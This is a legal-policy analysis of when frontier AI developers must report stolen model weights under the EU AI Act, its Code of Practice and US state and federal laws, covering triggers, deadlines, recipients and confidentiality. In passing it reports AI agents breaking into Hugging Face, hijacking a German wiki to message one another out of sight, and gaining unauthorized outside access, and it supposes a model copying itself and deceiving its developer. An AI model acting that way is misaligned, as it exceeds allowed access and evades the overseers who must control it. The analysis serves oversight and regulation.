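Article 73 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, and the European Commission promised guidance on this duty that would clarify definitions and give practical examples. The Commission's draft (2025) states that it does not cover the separate duty for models with systemic risk. Its examples may be persuasive there, because both duties rely on the definition in Article 3(49), but they don't settle whether weight theft is a serious incident.

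No later guidance appears to have closed this gap. In September 2026, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that the Act was still not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

### Non-signatories, unreleased models and older models

A provider that has not signed the Code still has to report serious incidents, but it has made no commitment about exfiltration. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. The AI Office may expect a non-signatory's own procedures to be comparable to the Code. Latham & Watkins argue that the Office can't hold non-signatories to the Code's exact requirements, because that would make a voluntary code compulsory.

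If someone stole a non-signatory's weights and no harm followed, the company could point out that Article 3(49) doesn't mention theft and that it never agreed to the Code, which does. Its position would be stronger than a signatory's. Companies that accept the Code may therefore have to disclose more than companies that reject it, even though the Code is supposed to help companies comply with the same law.

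Unreleased models, which may be the ones spies most want, are harder to classify. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the German think tank cep, suggests that this exclusion leaves a gap in the Act for incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, which involved an unreleased model and an internal evaluation. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), however, argues that the Act may cover models that a company never releases.

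The Commission has taken a position between the two. It told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model, including tests like those at OpenAI and Anthropic, might amount to placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Recital 97 of the Act gives this view some support. Under certain conditions, it exempts models used for purely internal processes, but it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. It also excludes models used only for research, development and prototyping before release. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that case-by-case assessment "is not enough for legal certainty".

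Whether a theft of weights must be reported may depend on how the company was using the model. If its engineers had relied on the model for months to write the code behind its public products, the Commission would have a good argument that the model was on the market. If the thief copied a model halfway through training, the research exclusion would fit much better. An unreleased version of a model already on sale falls in between, but the Code generally treats versions as parts of the same model, which favors reporting the theft.

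The Act may also apply more easily when a model escapes than when a person steals it. The research exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act can't leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. A model that copies itself to an outside server has started operating there, but weights that an engineer carries out on a drive have not, at least until somebody runs them. The gap is smaller for signatories to the Code, who promise to report serious incidents throughout a model's life, including development before release. But the Code can't extend the Act to models that the Act excludes.

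The temporary exemption for models on the market before 2 August 2025 generally still runs until 2 August 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). When the Code came out in July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of its security chapter named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models in Europe. All three were on the market before the cutoff.

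If someone stole one of those models today, its provider would probably not yet have to report it under the Act, even if the theft led to a death. The Code has no similar cutoff, but it exists to help companies show compliance with the Act, so the AI Office would have little basis for a fine before August 2027. The exemption matters less each month as these models become outdated. It also may not cover harm that occurs after it ends. If a thief copied an old model in January 2027 and used it to attack a power grid that October, the provider would have to report the disruption once it learned of its model's role, because the duty would already have begun.

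### Reports and information requests in 2026

The first known reports under these rules concern models that attacked or misused other organizations' systems. OpenAI notified the AI Office of the break-in at Hugging Face. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required OpenAI to do so, but they warn that the Act might not cover future incidents. The break-in fits the Code's wording better than a person stealing weights would, because OpenAI's models clearly caused it.

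A second incident shows how unclear the threshold is. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another in about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered the activity, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier then confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report, but would not say when. The outlet noted that nothing had been stolen and nobody had demonstrated measurable harm, so it was unclear which duty the report was meant to satisfy.

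Euractiv contradicted this account on 18 September, stating that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. The conflict may come from confusion with OpenAI's earlier report on Hugging Face. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) paraphrased Regnier as saying that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, which would also fit the earlier report. The Next Web's account is more specific and relies on Reuters, but the published reports don't resolve the conflict.

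Euractiv also said that OpenAI had not filed a formal report about RubyGems, an online software registry that its agents had targeted in May. OpenAI said that the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm claims that they had tried to exploit a security flaw. Euractiv inferred that OpenAI may interpret "serious incidents" fairly narrowly. That is plausible, but a company that doubts an attack took place has a reason not to report it even under a broad interpretation. A company with a narrow interpretation might also decide that a theft with no known victim is not serious enough to report, but it would have to explain why the Code names exfiltration.

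The AI Office can ask companies for information without waiting for them to report an incident. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, and asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about Article 55. MLex reported that more than 30 companies received requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Under recital 115 of the Act, cybersecurity includes protection against model theft.

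Such requests can uncover a theft that the reporting duty doesn't cover. The Next Web notes that the Commission can fine a provider for supplying incomplete information, as well as for breaking the Act's main rules. If the AI Office asked a developer whether anyone had copied its weights in the past year, the developer could not leave out a theft on the ground that it wasn't a serious incident. But the office would have to think to ask, and the answer might arrive months after the theft.

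In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the office had also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The requests covered the break-in at Hugging Face and an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission followed up in November, asking how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their security and safety practices.

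The Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies in early December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission could open formal investigations before the end of the month. A decision in either case could give companies the first official interpretation of "serious incident" for general-purpose models, including whether the term covers unreleased models.

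## When the reporting clock starts and how long it runs

A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. These periods are hard to compare because the rules differ on how much a company must know before the period starts. A company may suspect a theft weeks before it can prove one.

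### Discovery, determination, belief and suspicion

California's 15-day reporting period runs from "discovering" the critical safety incident. The law doesn't define that word in its reporting section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, or in its definitions. On a narrow reading, a developer discovers an incident only when it knows that one has happened. California courts take a broader view of discovery when they apply time limits for lawsuits. In *Jolly v. Eli Lilly* (1988), the state's Supreme Court held that the time to sue starts once a person suspects, or should suspect, wrongdoing. That rule is meant to stop injured people from waiting too long to sue, so it is an imperfect guide to a duty to inform the government. Still, the 15-day period supports starting the clock early, because it gives a developer time to check a suspicion before reporting it.

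Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), New York's 72 hours start either at "a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred" or when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. A determination is a decision, such as a vote by the company's incident committee, so a company could put it off. Reasonable belief depends on the facts the company already has, so the company gains no time by refusing to draw the obvious conclusion. The section doesn't specify which starting point applies. It should be whichever comes first, since otherwise a company could avoid the deadline by never making a determination.

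Older commentary can be misleading about when the 72 hours start. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, quoted a description in which they ran only from a determination. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the version the legislature first passed started the clock when the developer learned of the incident or of facts supporting a reasonable belief that one had occurred. The final text keeps reasonable belief as a trigger and adds the determination.

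Illinois's deadline follows New York's rather than California's. Under the Illinois General Assembly text, developers have 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. The text doesn't mention a determination. But Representative Daniel Didech, who carried the bill in the Illinois House, told Cities 92.9 that developers must report incidents "within 72 hours of them occurring". That rule would be much stricter, because the deadline could pass before anyone noticed the theft.

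The proposed FRONTIER Act uses Illinois's standard and the same 72-hour deadline. The U.S. House of Representatives text makes this duty subject to another subsection, which gives the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to set up a reporting channel, so developers probably wouldn't face the deadline until the channel opened. Congress has shown little urgency. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month.

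Under the Code, the five days start when a signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement in the breach. The Code also covers cases where a signatory can only "suspect with reasonable likelihood" that its model helped cause the breach. The two phrases are an awkward fit, because a company that suspects something isn't aware of it in the ordinary sense. But if the five days started only when the company was certain, the wording about suspicion would have no effect, so the period should start once a suspicion is reasonably likely to be right.

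Lawyers usually treat suspicion as needing less evidence than belief, so the European deadline can pass before the American 72 hours have begun. The European deadline applies "save in exceptional circumstances", a phrase the Code doesn't define. The AI Act sets no number of days for these models and only requires providers to report "without undue delay", so a company that hasn't signed the Code has no fixed deadline.

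### The 24-hour rules

The three state laws and the federal bill set a shorter deadline for incidents that put someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The developer then has 24 hours to alert the police or, under the state laws, another suitable authority. The Code has no equivalent, and its shortest deadline is two days, for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

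Because of the injury condition, a person's theft of weights can't trigger the 24-hour rule by itself in the three states. Even if the thief sent the developer a note announcing an attack on a named hospital the next morning, the weights clause wouldn't trigger the rule. But if a model copied itself and deceived its developer to hide the copying, the incident could qualify under the deception clause without an injury. The 24-hour rule would then apply if the escaped model put someone's life in imminent danger.

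The federal bill would count the theft as a critical safety incident, so the only question would be whether the danger was imminent. The bill doesn't define "imminent" alone, but it defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" as one that is "present or impending". If a model with strong biology skills is stolen, nobody's death is impending unless there is some sign that the thief is about to use it, such as the note. An intruder's changes to a model that was helping to dispatch ambulances would also be a sign that deaths were impending.

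The federal wording has two flaws. The first is that the bill counts the 24 hours from when the developer "discovers a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk", while the state laws count from when it discovers the danger. Read literally, the bill could start the clock when the developer discovers the theft. If the note arrived ten days after that, the deadline would have passed nine days before the developer had any reason to think it applied. A more sensible reading is that a developer discovers such an incident only when it also knows of the danger. The second flaw is that the bill's 72-hour rule applies "except as provided" in the 24-hour rule, so a developer that had called the police might argue that it owed Commerce no report. The drafters probably meant developers to do both.

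### A theft discovered in stages

Suppose a frontier developer has signed the Code and sells its models in America and Europe. Someone breaks into its storage in February 2027, when all three state laws are in force.

- **Monday 1 February, 2:10 a.m.** A server sends three terabytes to an unfamiliar address. A monitoring program logs the transfer but gives it a low priority, because the company moves files of that size every night.
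- **Wednesday 3 February, 10 a.m.** A security analyst reads the log. The server holds training data as well as the weights of the newest model, and the analyst can't tell which files went out, but suspects that someone has stolen the weights.
- **Tuesday 9 February, 4 p.m.** Forensic staff confirm that an intruder opened the weights with a stolen administrator password.
- **Tuesday 9 March, 11 a.m.** The staff recover a deleted record proving that the intruder copied the whole file.

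The table shows when each report would be due if the theft were reportable, so it leaves out the injury condition. It is also based on the assumptions that Congress has passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced, that Commerce's reporting channel is open, and that the Code covers a theft that has caused no further harm.

| Text | What starts the clock | Clock starts | Report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | Suspicion with reasonable likelihood | Wednesday 3 February | Monday 8 February |
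| FRONTIER Act bill | Facts supporting a reasonable belief | Tuesday 9 February, 4 p.m. | Friday 12 February, 4 p.m. |
| New York RAISE Act | A determination, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | Tuesday 9 February, 4 p.m. | Friday 12 February, 4 p.m. |
| Illinois SB 315 | Facts supporting a reasonable belief | Tuesday 9 February, 4 p.m. | Friday 12 February, 4 p.m. |
| California SB 53 | Discovery | Tuesday 9 February | Wednesday 24 February |

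The European report is due the day before the forensic staff confirm anything. The American dates depend on how much the analyst knew on Wednesday. If the analyst had also noticed that the administrator was on a flight during the login, the facts together would probably support a reasonable belief, and the 72 hours would end at 10 a.m. on Saturday 6 February. California's deadline would move to 18 February if a court treated a well-founded suspicion as discovery.

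Misjudging when the clock starts could be expensive under the federal bill, which allows penalties of up to $1 million a day. If a court decided that a report was due on the morning of 6 February and the developer filed it on the afternoon of 12 February, the maximum penalty would be at least $6 million.

The proof of copying in March doesn't start a new clock, because unauthorized access alone is enough to require a report under all the American texts. If they covered only exfiltration, the developer could argue that it had discovered nothing reportable until 9 March, and its report to California wouldn't be due until 24 March.

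Because of the injury condition, none of the three state deadlines applies in this example unless somebody is hurt. Suppose a gang uses the copy in an attack that injures someone on 10 June, and the police show the developer the connection at 9 a.m. on Monday 13 September. The developer must then report by 9 a.m. on Thursday 16 September in New York and Illinois, and by Tuesday 28 September in California. All three deadlines fall more than seven months after its staff confirmed the break-in.

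The sponsor's press release, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate), listed the 72-hour deadline among the protections that go beyond California's law. The deadline is twelve days shorter than California's, but when weights are stolen, months could pass before the clock starts.

### After the first report

Under the Code, the developer must update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. If it sends the first report on 8 February, the first update is due by 8 March. The proof of copying would arrive a day too late for that update. The developer could wait to report it until the next update, due by 5 April, though it would do better to report it at once. A final report is due within 60 days of resolution, so if the developer resolves the incident on 30 April, it has until 29 June.

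It isn't obvious when a theft of weights is resolved, since nobody can be sure of recovering every copy. Under the Code's glossary, an incident is resolved once the company has adopted measures to rectify the harm, "if possible", and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. The words "if possible" allow a company to treat the incident as resolved while the thief still has the file. Within a few weeks, it could repair the storage system, replace its keys, reassess the risks and stop sending updates. The AI Office should probably object if the company has made no effort to find the copy, because the stolen file is still the main source of risk.

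The American texts require no further reports. Under the three state laws, a developer "may" file an amended report if it learns more, and the federal bill would let developers amend their reports as necessary. In the example, a developer that reported an intrusion to New York on 12 February would have no express duty to add in March that the intruder had taken everything. New York could close this gap without new legislation. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) shows that the new AI office in the state's financial regulator may consider requiring further information after a critical safety incident.

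### Whose knowledge counts

None of the texts specifies whose knowledge counts as the company's. American courts usually fill such gaps with the law of agency, under which a company generally knows what its employees learn about matters within their duties. Finding thefts is the analyst's job, so whatever the analyst knew on Wednesday morning probably counted at once, even if no executive heard of it until Friday. A rumor about the theft that a salesperson overheard would be less likely to count.

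Executives matter more for a determination under New York law, because deciding that an incident has occurred may require someone with authority. The section doesn't specify that the developer must make the determination, but a determination by the police can hardly start the developer's clock if the developer never heard of it.

An outside firm that the developer pays to monitor its storage is in much the same position as the analyst. A cloud host's position is less clear, but it normally runs its servers on its own account rather than as its customer's agent, so the developer probably learns of a break-in there only when the host tells it.

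The thief's own knowledge shouldn't count as the company's, or an engineer who stole the weights would start the employer's clock by doing so. Agency law has an exception for employees who act against the company's interests. The federal health-privacy rules expressly attribute to a company the knowledge of its staff and agents, except the person who committed the breach. They also treat a breach as discovered on the day reasonable diligence would have revealed it. The AI laws could adopt both rules with little change.

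An automated monitor isn't a person, so Monday's log entry wouldn't normally start a clock by itself. That answer is harder to defend if an AI agent reviews the logs. Suppose the agent wrote in a ticket on Monday morning that someone had probably stolen the weights, and nobody opened the ticket until Wednesday. The company would have had both the evidence and the conclusion in writing for two days. If only human readers counted, a company could delay its deadline by leaving all its monitoring to software and checking the results once a month. A better rule would start the clock when a competent security team would have read the ticket, which should be within hours for a warning about stolen weights.

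New York's AI office could adopt such a rule, since it has general power to make regulations under the act. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that California's agency has no such broad power. Developers there may therefore have to wait for a court or the legislature to say what "discovering" means.

### Whether a company can delay by not investigating

In the example, the developer could leave the analyst's ticket open and never call in the forensic staff, so it might never learn enough to support a reasonable belief. Under the reasonable-belief standard, a company can't ignore the facts it has, but the American reporting clauses don't expressly require it to look for more. California's standard is even easier to exploit if "discovery" means actual knowledge.

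Courts have a partial remedy in the doctrine of willful blindness. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court treated a company as knowing a fact if it believed the fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. By analogy, an executive who cancelled forensic work for fear of what it might find would still be treated as knowing about the unauthorized access. The doctrine wouldn't cover a company that had too few analysts, or one whose logs expired before anybody read them.

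Signatories of the Code have less room to delay, mainly because the five-day clock starts with the analyst's suspicion and keeps running even if the company cancels the investigation. They also promise to investigate the causes and effects of serious incidents and to provide resources that match an incident's severity. A company could still avoid suspicion by monitoring its storage badly. That would breach separate security commitments in the Code, but the state laws set no minimum level of monitoring.

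### How long intruders stay undetected

In the example, the developer's analyst noticed the transfer after two days, which is quick. Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, publishes yearly figures on how long intruders remain in a network before the victim learns of them. Its *M-Trends 2025* report gave a median of 11 days for 2024, down from 416 days in 2011. The median was 10 days when victims found the intruder themselves and 26 days when an outside party, such as the police, told them. More than half of the victims first learned of the intrusion from someone outside their organization.

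Eleven days is ample time to steal a model, since three terabytes take less than seven hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second. If a thief copied the weights on the first day and the developer noticed 11 days later, the report would be due two weeks after the theft under a 72-hour rule and nearly four weeks after it under California's 15-day rule.

The median probably understates the delay for the thefts that matter most. It includes attacks by ransomware gangs, who reveal themselves when they demand payment, and leaves out intrusions that nobody ever found. Spies try to stay hidden. In September 2025, Google researchers reported that hackers they linked to China had targeted American law firms, software providers and technology companies with malware called Brickstorm. The intruders had gone unnoticed for an average of 393 days, and many victims no longer had logs from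 the time of the break-in.

Frontier developers presumably watch their weights more closely than a law firm watches its email, but they don't notice everything. For example, outside researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had taken over the German wiki. If a spy stays hidden for a year, a deadline of 72 hours rather than 15 days makes little difference to when the government hears about the theft. Better monitoring could bring the report forward by months, and keeping logs longer would leave investigators something to examine. Davis Wright Tremaine advises developers to prepare for the New York law by setting up systems that look for unauthorized access to weights, but the law does not impose this standard.

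### Speed and accuracy

A short deadline leads to some mistaken reports, because an analyst who has just noticed a strange transfer may not be able to tell a theft from a misdirected backup. Most strange transfers are probably harmless. Spending the first three days drafting a report also leaves a developer with fewer people to shut the intruder out.

Under the American state laws, a report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. An engineer could write that in an hour. The first report under the Code covers seven kinds of information, but signatories can note what they don't yet know.

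Fear of being wrong is a bigger obstacle. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, New York's penalties apply to inaccurate information as well as to failures to report, which gives large developers a reason to wait until they are sure. The firm sensibly advises companies to make sure they can tell a technical bug from a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but in the example the forensic staff needed six days after the analyst's first suspicion. Regulators should make clear that they won't penalize an honest early report that turns out to be mistaken.

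Waiting doesn't necessarily make a report much more accurate. By 24 February, when California's report would be due, the developer might know more about how the intruder got in than it did on 12 February. But it still wouldn't know whether the intruder had copied the weights, because the proof came in March. The intruder would also have had another twelve days to move the file off a rented server that the police might have seized.

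Reporting rules for weights would be better if they separated the warning from the explanation. A developer could send a one-paragraph notice within 72 hours of when unauthorized access seems reasonably likely, and a fuller account two weeks later. If the suspected theft turned out to be a misdirected backup, the developer could withdraw the notice the next day. The Code comes closest to this, but it allows five days for the first report and requires more detail in it than officials need to start looking for a thief.

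## Who receives the report and who else may see it

In all three states, developers report critical safety incidents to a civilian office that can't make arrests or seize servers. A prompt report of stolen weights therefore does the most good if that office alerts an agency that can, such as the FBI, or warns other companies that face the same intruder. The state laws allow some of this sharing but don't require it, and they let officials keep the reports from the public.

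### The offices that receive reports

Developers and members of the public can file SB 53 reports confidentially through a secure portal on the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* web page. The page belongs to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, part of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The center is a good place to report stolen weights because it already deals with cyberattacks, and its members under state law include the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. SB 53 requires Cal OES to review every report from a developer but doesn't give it the power to demand server logs or question employees about a theft.

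In New York, reports will go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in the Department of Financial Services (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The department has some relevant experience, because it already collects 72-hour notices of cyberattacks from the banks and insurers it supervises. DIGIT has started late. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported the office's first full-time hire on 21 September, little more than three months before the law takes effect. Funding should be less of a problem, because the amended act charges large developers for the whole cost of administering the law (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*).

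In Illinois, developers report to the state's Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The agency administers the law in consultation with the attorney general, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Summaries differ on whether developers must also report to the attorney general directly. Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* names both the agency and the attorney general as recipients, while Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes a single channel run by the agency. A cautious developer can send the attorney general a copy.

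Under the FRONTIER Act, reports would go to the proposed Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Under Secretary couldn't directly demand the records of a theft. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, however, the Under Secretary could respond to a critical safety incident by ordering an extra assessment by the company's licensed outside assessor and then reading the supporting material, but only if the company is a "very large" developer.

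| Text | Who receives the ordinary report | Who hears within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Who can seek a penalty for a missing report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Cal OES | Police or another suitable authority | State attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act | DIGIT | Police or another suitable authority | State attorney general |
| Illinois SB 315 | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | Police or another suitable authority | State attorney general |
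| FRONTIER Act bill | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | A police agency with jurisdiction | US attorney general, and state attorneys general who opt in |
| EU AI Act | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No separate rule | European Commission |

The AI Office has the strongest powers of these recipients, since it can demand documents and the Commission can impose fines. The AI Act doesn't define when it is "appropriate" to tell national authorities as well. If an intruder copied the weights from a data center in Ireland, the Irish authorities would be an obvious choice, because local police could examine the machines.

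In an emergency, the state laws let the developer report to any authority that suits the incident, which could be a city police department. The FBI would be a better choice for a break-in from abroad, but the laws don't name it.

### What a report must contain

In all three states, a report needs only four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether the incident involved internal use of a frontier model. The federal bill omits the short statement.

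Suppose an intruder uses an unknown flaw in a developer's remote-access software to get into its storage and copy the weights. The developer could cover all four required items in a few sentences without naming the software, the model, the address the weights were sent to or the likely thief. Police and other companies would need those facts most. Cal OES could add questions to its form, but SB 53 doesn't clearly oblige anyone to answer them.

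The item on internal use seems meant for incidents caused by a model that the company runs in-house, such as an AI agent that copies its own weights. It is less clear whether the item applies when a person steals a model that the company's engineers use every day. The distinction matters because California and New York protect reports about internal use more strictly than other incident reports.

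### Confidentiality

SB 53 exempts incident reports from the California Public Records Act, so Cal OES can refuse a journalist's request for one. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) contains a matching exemption from that state's Freedom of Information Law. Illinois's law probably has one too, since Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), a bill with the same name and sponsor, would have amended the list of exemptions in the state's records law.

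These exemptions let an agency withhold a report, but they don't by themselves forbid the agency to publish it or stop the developer from announcing the theft. In California and New York, the exemption covers reports submitted to the designated office, so it doesn't clearly protect a developer's emergency notice to the police. The general exemptions for police investigations would usually protect that notice.

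The rules on which officials may read a report have more gaps. California requires Cal OES to limit access to staff with "a specific need to know", but only for reports related to internal use of frontier models. New York's limit also covers only those reports. If a developer answered "no" to the question about internal use, its account of how an intruder reached the weights might get less protection inside the agency than a routine risk summary. Both agencies can and should apply the stricter rule to every report.

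The federal bill has the opposite weakness. Its need-to-know limit covers every incident report, but its exemption from the federal Freedom of Information Act covers only material from the outside assessments. Incident reports would depend on that act's general exemptions for confidential business information, police investigations and classified material. Those would probably protect a description of the intruder's method but might not always protect the fact that a theft occurred. The bill calls the reporting channel confidential, but that wording alone would not create an exemption, because a 2009 law requires new statutes to expressly cite the relevant clause of the Freedom of Information Act. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence that exempts incident reports and cites that clause.

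Developers can redact trade secrets and security details from the safety documents they publish, but not from incident reports, which go only to the government. CalMatters, a nonprofit news site, reported that California's incident reports may still be redacted before legislators see them. SB 53 doesn't mention such redactions, but it requires Cal OES and the attorney general to "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security when they pass a report on, and they could address those risks by redacting parts of it.

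In Europe, Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to keep confidential what they learn under the Act, including trade secrets and information whose release would harm an investigation or public security. They must also store it securely and delete it when they no longer need it. Article 55 applies these rules to reports about models with systemic risk. Anyone can request documents from EU institutions under a separate law, but the Commission can refuse in order to protect public security, commercial interests or an investigation. So far it has kept the contents of reports secret, though its spokesperson publicly confirmed that OpenAI had filed one.

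### Sharing with other officials

Under California's SB 53, Cal OES or the attorney general may send a report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". Neither has to send it to anyone, though CalMatters wrote that reports will go to legislators and the governor. "Appropriate state agencies" probably refers to California's own agencies, so it is doubtful whether Cal OES could send a report to New York.

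New York's office may send reports to any other government body, and it "shall consider" sending them to the state's attorney general. The office may take trade secrets and security risks into account but, unlike California's, doesn't have to. The sponsor's press release from the New York State Senate lists wider access to incident reports among the law's advantages over California's. Officials do get wider access, but the public gets no more than in California.

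New York could therefore share reports with the other 49 states without a new law. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes doing so over a secure platform that financial regulators already use. This would help states that have no reporting law of their own. But New York's exemption protects a report held by another agency only where New York law applies. Another state would handle requests for the report under its own records law, so New York should get a written promise of confidentiality before sharing a report.

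The federal bill would allow wider sharing. Any state attorney general could opt in to receive the incident reports sent to Commerce, apparently including those from companies based elsewhere, and could then sue a developer for breaking the reporting rules. Because the bill overrides the state reporting laws, the state offices that receive reports under those laws would lose them, and the attorneys general would partly take their place.

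If all fifty attorneys general opted in, fifty more offices would hold a description of how someone stole a frontier model. The bill's need-to-know limit applies only to the Under Secretary, and each state's records law would apply to the copy that state holds. The bill allows but doesn't require Commerce to write rules for sending the reports securely. For stolen weights, it would be safer to send the attorneys general a short notice and let them read the full report on a federal system.

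If New York's office accepts a federal reporting law as equivalent to the state's own, developers that choose to follow the federal law must send New York a copy of each report at the same time as they send it to the federal government. California has no such rule, so Cal OES could stop receiving reports if it accepts a federal law.

EU authorities may exchange confidential information with each other. The Commission and member states may also share it with foreign regulators, but only under an agreement that guarantees confidentiality.

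### When the thief may be a foreign government

SB 53 and New York's law both allow the state to tell a federal security agency that a foreign government may have stolen a model, but neither requires it. Their clauses on sharing reports mention national security only as a risk to weigh before sharing one, although it is also the best reason to do so. The office that receives the report might not realize that the theft was foreign, because none of the four items a report must include concerns who did it.

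California's Government Code gives the state's cybersecurity center a wider mandate than SB 53 does. It directs the center to work closely with the Department of Homeland Security and to share threat information it receives from companies. That seems to include reports of stolen weights. But this instruction is general, and a developer that wanted to keep the theft secret could argue that the more specific "may" in SB 53 takes priority.

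The FRONTIER Act would send the report to the U.S. Department of Commerce, whose main work isn't catching spies. The bill doesn't require Commerce to tell the FBI, the NSA or CISA. Its need-to-know limit shouldn't stop Commerce from telling them, since an agent investigating the theft needs to know about it. The 24-hour rule for emergencies wouldn't help, because an intelligence service that quietly copies a model gives no sign of imminent danger.

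Because of the injury condition in the state laws, the AI Office in Brussels could be the first government office to learn of a theft in California, if the developer has signed the Code of Practice. Nothing requires the AI Office to tell the American authorities. The agreements under which it can share confidential information are with foreign regulators, so they don't cover the FBI, which is not a regulator.

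Most developers would probably call the FBI themselves. Stealing trade secrets for a foreign government has been a federal crime since 1996, and the bureau can get warrants that a company can't. Requiring the state office to send any report of stolen weights to the FBI and CISA within a day would take little effort, and it would matter when a developer reports only to the state.

### Warning other developers

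Suppose rival developers use the same flawed remote-access software as the company that lost its weights. None of the American texts requires anyone to warn them. SB 53's list of permitted recipients includes no companies, so Cal OES apparently can't give the rivals the report. It could still tell them about the flaw without naming the victim, and the Government Code makes Cal OES's cybersecurity center responsible for warning nongovernmental partners about cyberattacks. But the center would need to know which software had the flaw, and the developer doesn't have to include that in its report.

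New York could go further, since its office may consider requiring more information after an incident, along with "sharing plans and protocols". The office could use this power to require developers to supply technical clues, such as the intruder's network addresses, in a form it can pass on. In Europe, Article 78 lets authorities issue warnings despite the confidentiality rules but doesn't require them to.

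Companies can also warn each other. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Developers outside the group might miss these warnings, and members may hesitate to admit a theft to their closest competitors. Telling the company that makes the exploited software may work better, because it can send a fix to all its customers without naming the developer that was attacked.

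The federal government also wants to coordinate the sharing of intelligence about AI threats across critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, according to Mintz's *NY Enacts RAISE Act Amid Federal AI Security Push* (2026). Hospitals and utilities could learn through such a network that criminals have a model that is good at hacking. The network would help the three rivals only if AI developers could join it too.

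### The annual summaries

The public may learn something from the annual reports that the receiving offices must write. This duty starts on 1 January 2027 in California and a year later in New York, and Illinois's first report is due by January 2029. The FRONTIER Act would require a similar report to Congress and the president by 1 January 2028. The AI Act doesn't require an annual summary of incidents reported by model providers.

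The American summaries will contain "anonymized and aggregated" information about the incidents the office has reviewed. They must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security. California's first summary should cover 2026, and it may be very short because Cal OES decided that the break-in at Hugging Face didn't have to be reported.

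It is hard to keep a developer anonymous when there are so few of them. New York will publish a list of the large frontier developers that register with it, and the federal bill would create another. If the list had ten names and the summary mentioned one theft of weights, an outsider would have ten candidates and each of the other developers would have nine. If the summary added that the model was unreleased and unusually good at biology, two or three might remain, and a delayed product launch or a company-wide password change could then reveal the victim.

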